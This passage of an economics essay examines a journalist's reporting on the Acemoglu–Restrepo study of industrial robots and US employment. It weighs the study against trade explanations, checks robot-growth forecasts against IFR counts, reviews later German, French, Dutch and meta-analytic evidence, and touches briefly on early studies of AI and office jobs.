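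Baker points to the timing of factory job losses. Manufacturing lost 3.4 million jobs between December 2000 and December 2007, while the trade deficit grew to nearly 6 percent of GDP. Productivity had also risen substantially between 1970 and 2000, but factories lost very few jobs then because they were producing more. He says the difference after 2000 was the deficit. The timing counts against robots as the main cause, though it doesn't show how many jobs were lost to trade. Even if all 670,000 jobs attributed to robots had been manufacturing jobs lost in those seven years, they would make up only a fifth of the loss.

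Miller's sentence is easier to defend if "long-term" refers to many decades and "automation" to machines of every kind. She had argued this three months earlier. Miller (2016), in *The long-term jobs killer is not China. It's automation*, quotes the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz, who said that over the long term automation had mattered much more than trade and that "it's not even close." Autor told her much the same. Her best example is the steel industry, which lost 400,000 workers, three quarters of its workforce, between 1962 and 2005, while its shipments did not fall. Researchers traced the job losses to a new kind of mill, and the effect remained after they accounted for trade and unions. She also cites a Ball State University analysis that attributes only 13 percent of lost manufacturing jobs to trade and the rest to productivity. That evidence is weaker because rising productivity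 need not reduce employment when output grows, as Baker's example of 1970 to 2000 shows.

Read this way, her claim may well be true, and Mishel and Bivens go too far when they say she reported that the study found larger effects from robots than from trade with China. But a study of one kind of machine over 17 years gives little support to a claim about all machines over many decades. Katz's long haul would include steel mills, which are not industrial robots. In the same December article, Miller reported that trade with China had cost 2 million to 2.4 million jobs, at least about three times the highest total for robots. She could have set that figure beside the 670,000, but she left it out.

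### The productivity puzzle

Miller also writes that the paper helps explain why, if machines are replacing workers, productivity has not been rising. She says productivity has grown faster in manufacturing than elsewhere, and the effect now shows up in employment too. Baker replies that this does not explain the problem, because manufacturing productivity has almost always grown faster. Its growth had also slowed sharply, from 2.9 percent a year between 1950 and 2000 to less than 1.2 percent over the decade before he wrote and less than 0.5 percent over the last five years of that decade. Most of the slowdown came after 2007, the end of the study's main period.

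The study contains a partial answer, different from Miller's. In the 2017 model, one more robot per thousand workers raises GDP by only 0.13 percent. Together with the fall in employment, that means output per worker rose by roughly 1 percent over the whole period, too little to notice in national statistics. This explains how robots could hurt some places without visibly raising national productivity, but not why productivity growth slowed.

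## What later evidence shows

Miller predicts that the number of jobs lost to robots "will rise because industrial robots are expected to quadruple," but she doesn't say where, by when or according to whom. The decade in question has now ended. Economists have also studied robots in later years, in other countries and inside individual firms.

### The forecast that robots would quadruple

The forecast comes from the Boston Consulting Group, which in 2015 published two scenarios for the number of industrial robots worldwide by 2025. The number quadruples in the aggressive scenario and grows less than threefold in the conservative one. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each scenario's effect on the United States, assuming every new robot had the national effect they had estimated for 1990 to 2007. Miller mentions only the aggressive scenario.

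| | World stock, 2025 relative to 2015 | Robots added per thousand US workers | Employment ratio (percentage points) | Wage growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scenario | 4 times | 5.25 | −0.94 to −1.76 | −1.3 to −2.6 |
| Conservative scenario | under 3 times | about 3 | −0.54 to −1 | −0.75 to −1.5 |
| Outcome | 3.1 times | about 1.5 | −0.3 to −0.5, if the effect per robot held | −0.4 to −0.8, if the effect per robot held |

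Nobody has observed the losses in the last row. They apply the 2017 estimates to the robots that American factories appear to have added.

Worldwide, the forecast was too high but not unreasonable. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted about 1,631,600 robots at the end of 2015 (*Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots*, 2016) and reported that the stock reached 5 million in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). That is 3.1 times as many, just above the conservative scenario but short of the 6.5 million that quadrupling would have required. It is also in the middle of the 4 to 6 million range that Acemoglu and Restrepo quote for 2025.

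In the United States, growth fell well short of both scenarios. American factories had 393,700 robots in 2024, according to IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). Robot density is the best guide to the 2015 stock. The country had 176 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2015, and IFR now puts the figure at 307. If the number of manufacturing workers stayed about the same, factories had roughly 226,000 robots in 2015. They installed almost 38,500 more in 2025, and if they retired as many as in the year before, they ended 2025 with about 410,000. On these estimates, the stock grew by some 180,000 robots, to about 1.8 times its 2015 level. Since 120,000 robots amounted to about one per thousand workers in the original study, the increase is about 1.5 per thousand.

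This estimate is rough, but a simpler calculation also rules out the aggressive scenario, which required about 630,000 additional American robots. IFR puts annual installations in the United States at between 26,200 and 40,400. Ten years at the top of that range would have added only 404,000 robots, even if factories had retired none.

Acemoglu and Restrepo seem to have assumed that the American stock would grow as fast as the world's. Their 5.25 additional robots per thousand workers is exactly three times 1.75, which is close to the number the country already had. Most of the growth happened in China instead. Müller (2025) reports in *World Robotics 2025* that China had 43 percent of the world's robots in 2024. China also installed 59 percent of the new ones in 2025. In 2016, before the paper came out, IFR expected the stock to grow by 16 percent a year in Asia and 9 percent in the Americas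 through 2019. Ten years at 9 percent would multiply a stock by about 2.4.

Miller took the geographical assumption from the paper, so it is hard to blame her for it. But she dropped the lower scenario and turned a conditional projection into a statement that losses "will rise." Acemoglu and Restrepo had qualified any such extrapolation by warning that some economic adjustments to new technology might emerge slowly, and that employment and wages might respond differently once the number of robots passed some threshold.

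The direction of her forecast could still be right. If each additional robot eliminated between 3 and 5.6 jobs, as in the 2017 estimates, 180,000 robots would have eliminated another 540,000 to 1 million. This holds only if robots had the same effect after 2007 as before.

### American labor markets after 2007

The robot industry argued that the effect had reversed. *US-Industry* (2016), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reported that American industry installed around 135,000 robots between 2010 and 2015, led by carmakers, and that employment in the car industry grew by 230,000 in the same years. The federation presents this as robots bringing jobs back to the United States.

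The comparison starts just after the financial crisis, when car sales and car employment had collapsed. Carmakers would have rehired many of the laid-off workers with or without robots. The number of robots in the industry increased considerably between 2011 and 2015, but employment grew so fast that robot density rose only from 1,103 to 1,218 per 10,000 workers. The federation also represents companies that sell robots. Its figures show that an industry can add robots and workers at the same time, but not what employment would have been without the robots.

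Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, compared American local labor markets between 2005 and 2016 by their exposure to robots, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had. Early in the period, more exposed places had worse employment and wages, as in the original study, but in the later years the relationship turned positive.

One explanation is that the balance between the displacement effect and the productivity effect changed. Firms may have first automated the tasks that were easiest to take from people, or later robots may have needed more people to work alongside them. Another explanation is the business cycle. The places most exposed to robots are largely carmaking areas, which were hit hard by the recession and then rebounded. The recession could have exaggerated the harm from robots, and the recovery could have hidden it. Acemoglu and Restrepo's own estimates fit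 this explanation, because the job losses they measured were larger when they extended the period into the recession.

These explanations are difficult to separate because the data include only one recession and one recovery. Either way, Chung and Lee's result makes it unsafe to apply the job losses per robot from 1990 to 2007 to robots installed later. The figure of 540,000 to 1 million additional losses is therefore best read as an implication of Miller's forecast, and there is no evidence yet that those losses happened.

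### Industries and regions in other countries

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied robots before Acemoglu and Restrepo did, using the same robot data. They compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, rather than comparing places. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this work "pioneering" and summarize the 2015 version as finding that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skill workers. In the published version, *Robots at Work* (2018), Graetz and Michaels estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth. They found no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it declined.

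Acemoglu and Restrepo's study and Graetz and Michaels's study cover nearly the same years but disagree about total employment, partly because they measure different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare commuting zones, so their comparison includes local demand spillovers. Graetz and Michaels compare industries, which does not attribute those spillovers to the industry that cut jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's lower national estimate also leaves out the spillovers, so it is closer to Graetz and Michaels's result. Graetz and Michaels also average over 17 countries, and that average may not describe the United States.

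Graetz and Michaels's productivity estimate is relevant to Miller's question of why productivity had not been rising. They estimated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Over 14 years that adds up to about 5 percent, several times the gain implied by Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. If the larger figure is right, robots noticeably raised productivity in the industries that used them, and the national slowdown had other causes.

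Germany offers a closer comparison because economists there have also used local labor markets. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues used administrative records from 1994 to 2014 and found that regions with more exposure to robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained enough service jobs to make up for the loss. A 2017 version of the study estimated the loss at about two manufacturing jobs per robot, or some 275,000 in all, which was nearly a quarter of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period.

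In exposed American commuting zones, by contrast, employment in services and retail fell along with manufacturing, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found no group of workers with offsetting gains. A shortage of robots cannot explain the German result, since Germany had 301 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2015 and the United States had 176. German manufacturers may have gained more export sales from lower costs, which would have supported local incomes. German works councils, which represent employees inside firms, may also have made it harder to dismiss people. The regional comparison alone does not establish either explanation, but together they give a reason to doubt that robots always cause losses like those in the United States.

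Dauth and colleagues also followed individual workers. Germans already employed in exposed industries tended to have more stable employment, because many moved to new tasks at the same plant. The burden fell mainly on young people entering the labor market, who found fewer factory jobs. More of them went to university instead of taking vocational training.

Acemoglu told Miller about a worker with ten years in Detroit who cannot move into health care. In Germany, that worker would probably have kept a job, and a teenager would not have been hired. Both cases reduce manufacturing employment by the same amount, so the American study cannot show how common each was.

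### Firms that adopt robots and firms that compete with them

Studies of individual firms often find that robots are associated with more jobs. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo identified 598 French manufacturing firms that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms made up about 1 percent of the firms in the data but had about 20 percent of manufacturing employment. They increased their employment by about 11 percent relative to other firms.

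By contrast, a 10-point increase in robot adoption among a firm's competitors went with a fall of about 2.5 percent in that firm's employment. Firms that adopted robots lowered their costs and so took customers from firms without them. When Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo combined the gains and losses, a 20-point increase in adoption across an industry went with a fall of about 3.2 percent in the industry's employment.

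If a firm buys robots and hires 100 people while its rivals let 150 go, a study of adopters would show a gain of 100 jobs, but a study of the whole industry would show a net loss of 50. Comparing adopters with their rivals is even more misleading, because the rivals' losses make the adopter's gain look larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo's American study avoids this problem because its exposure measure covers adopters and rivals together.

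Some of the 11 percent firm-level gain in the French estimates may have happened anyway, because firms that expect to grow are more likely to buy robots. That would make the gain even weaker evidence that robots create jobs. This problem matters less for the losses at competing firms, although a rival's decline could also have allowed the adopter to expand.

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2023), in *Robots and Workers*, found a similar division in the Netherlands between 2009 and 2020. Hours worked rose at firms with robots and fell at their competitors. Using records on individual workers, they also found that blue-collar workers whose tasks robots could do had lower earnings and employment, while other workers gained. So even when a firm's total payroll grows, workers whose tasks the robots took over may be worse off. This evidence supports Miller's emphasis on blue-collar losers better than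 her job totals do.

### What the studies show together

*Will Robot Replace Workers?*, a meta-analysis by Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies and 195 estimates of their effect on wages from 19 of those studies. The published results leaned negative partly because of publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals favor some findings over others. After correcting for it, Guarascio and colleagues found an average effect close to zero.

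The near-zero average is evidence against the idea that robots cause large job losses wherever they spread. It is weaker evidence about American commuting zones before 2007, because it combines many study designs, mixing gains at French adopters with losses at their rivals, and German regions with American ones. The average could be near zero because robots have little effect on jobs, or because losses in some places offset gains in others. The German and French results make the second explanation more plausible.

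For the same reason, the meta-analysis doesn't refute the study Miller reported. The study's local estimates for 1990 to 2007 held up under many checks, and none of these later studies measures the same places in the same years with a better method. The later work does weaken any claim that a robot eliminates the same number of jobs in every time and place, and Miller's phrase "for every robot" reads like such a claim.

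### Artificial intelligence and office jobs

Miller ended her article by asking whether technologies such as machine learning and driverless cars would have similar effects "but on many more people." She and Courtney Cox took up part of that question in August 2023 in *In Reversal Because of A.I., Office Jobs Are Now More at Risk*, which reported research showing that language models such as ChatGPT had the most effect on the tasks of educated, well-paid office workers, who were slightly more likely to be women. Like Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, this finding is not an estimate of job losses.

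Early data on AI and employment are mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment after late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Markets* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found almost no effect on average earnings or hours. Both findings can be right if firms keep experienced staff and hire fewer beginners, as German factories did. AI systems have become far more capable since these data were collected, so neither result settles what happens next.

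The robot estimates can't show how AI software will affect jobs. They measure jobs lost per robot, and software has no comparable unit because a firm can give one model to thousands of employees at once. Office workers also live in different places from car workers, and a chatbot may help with a task without taking it over. The estimates may become outdated even for factory robots. The IFR expects AI to let robots do more kinds of work and easier programming to make them cheaper to install. These changes would affect how many workers a robot displaces and how much money it saves.
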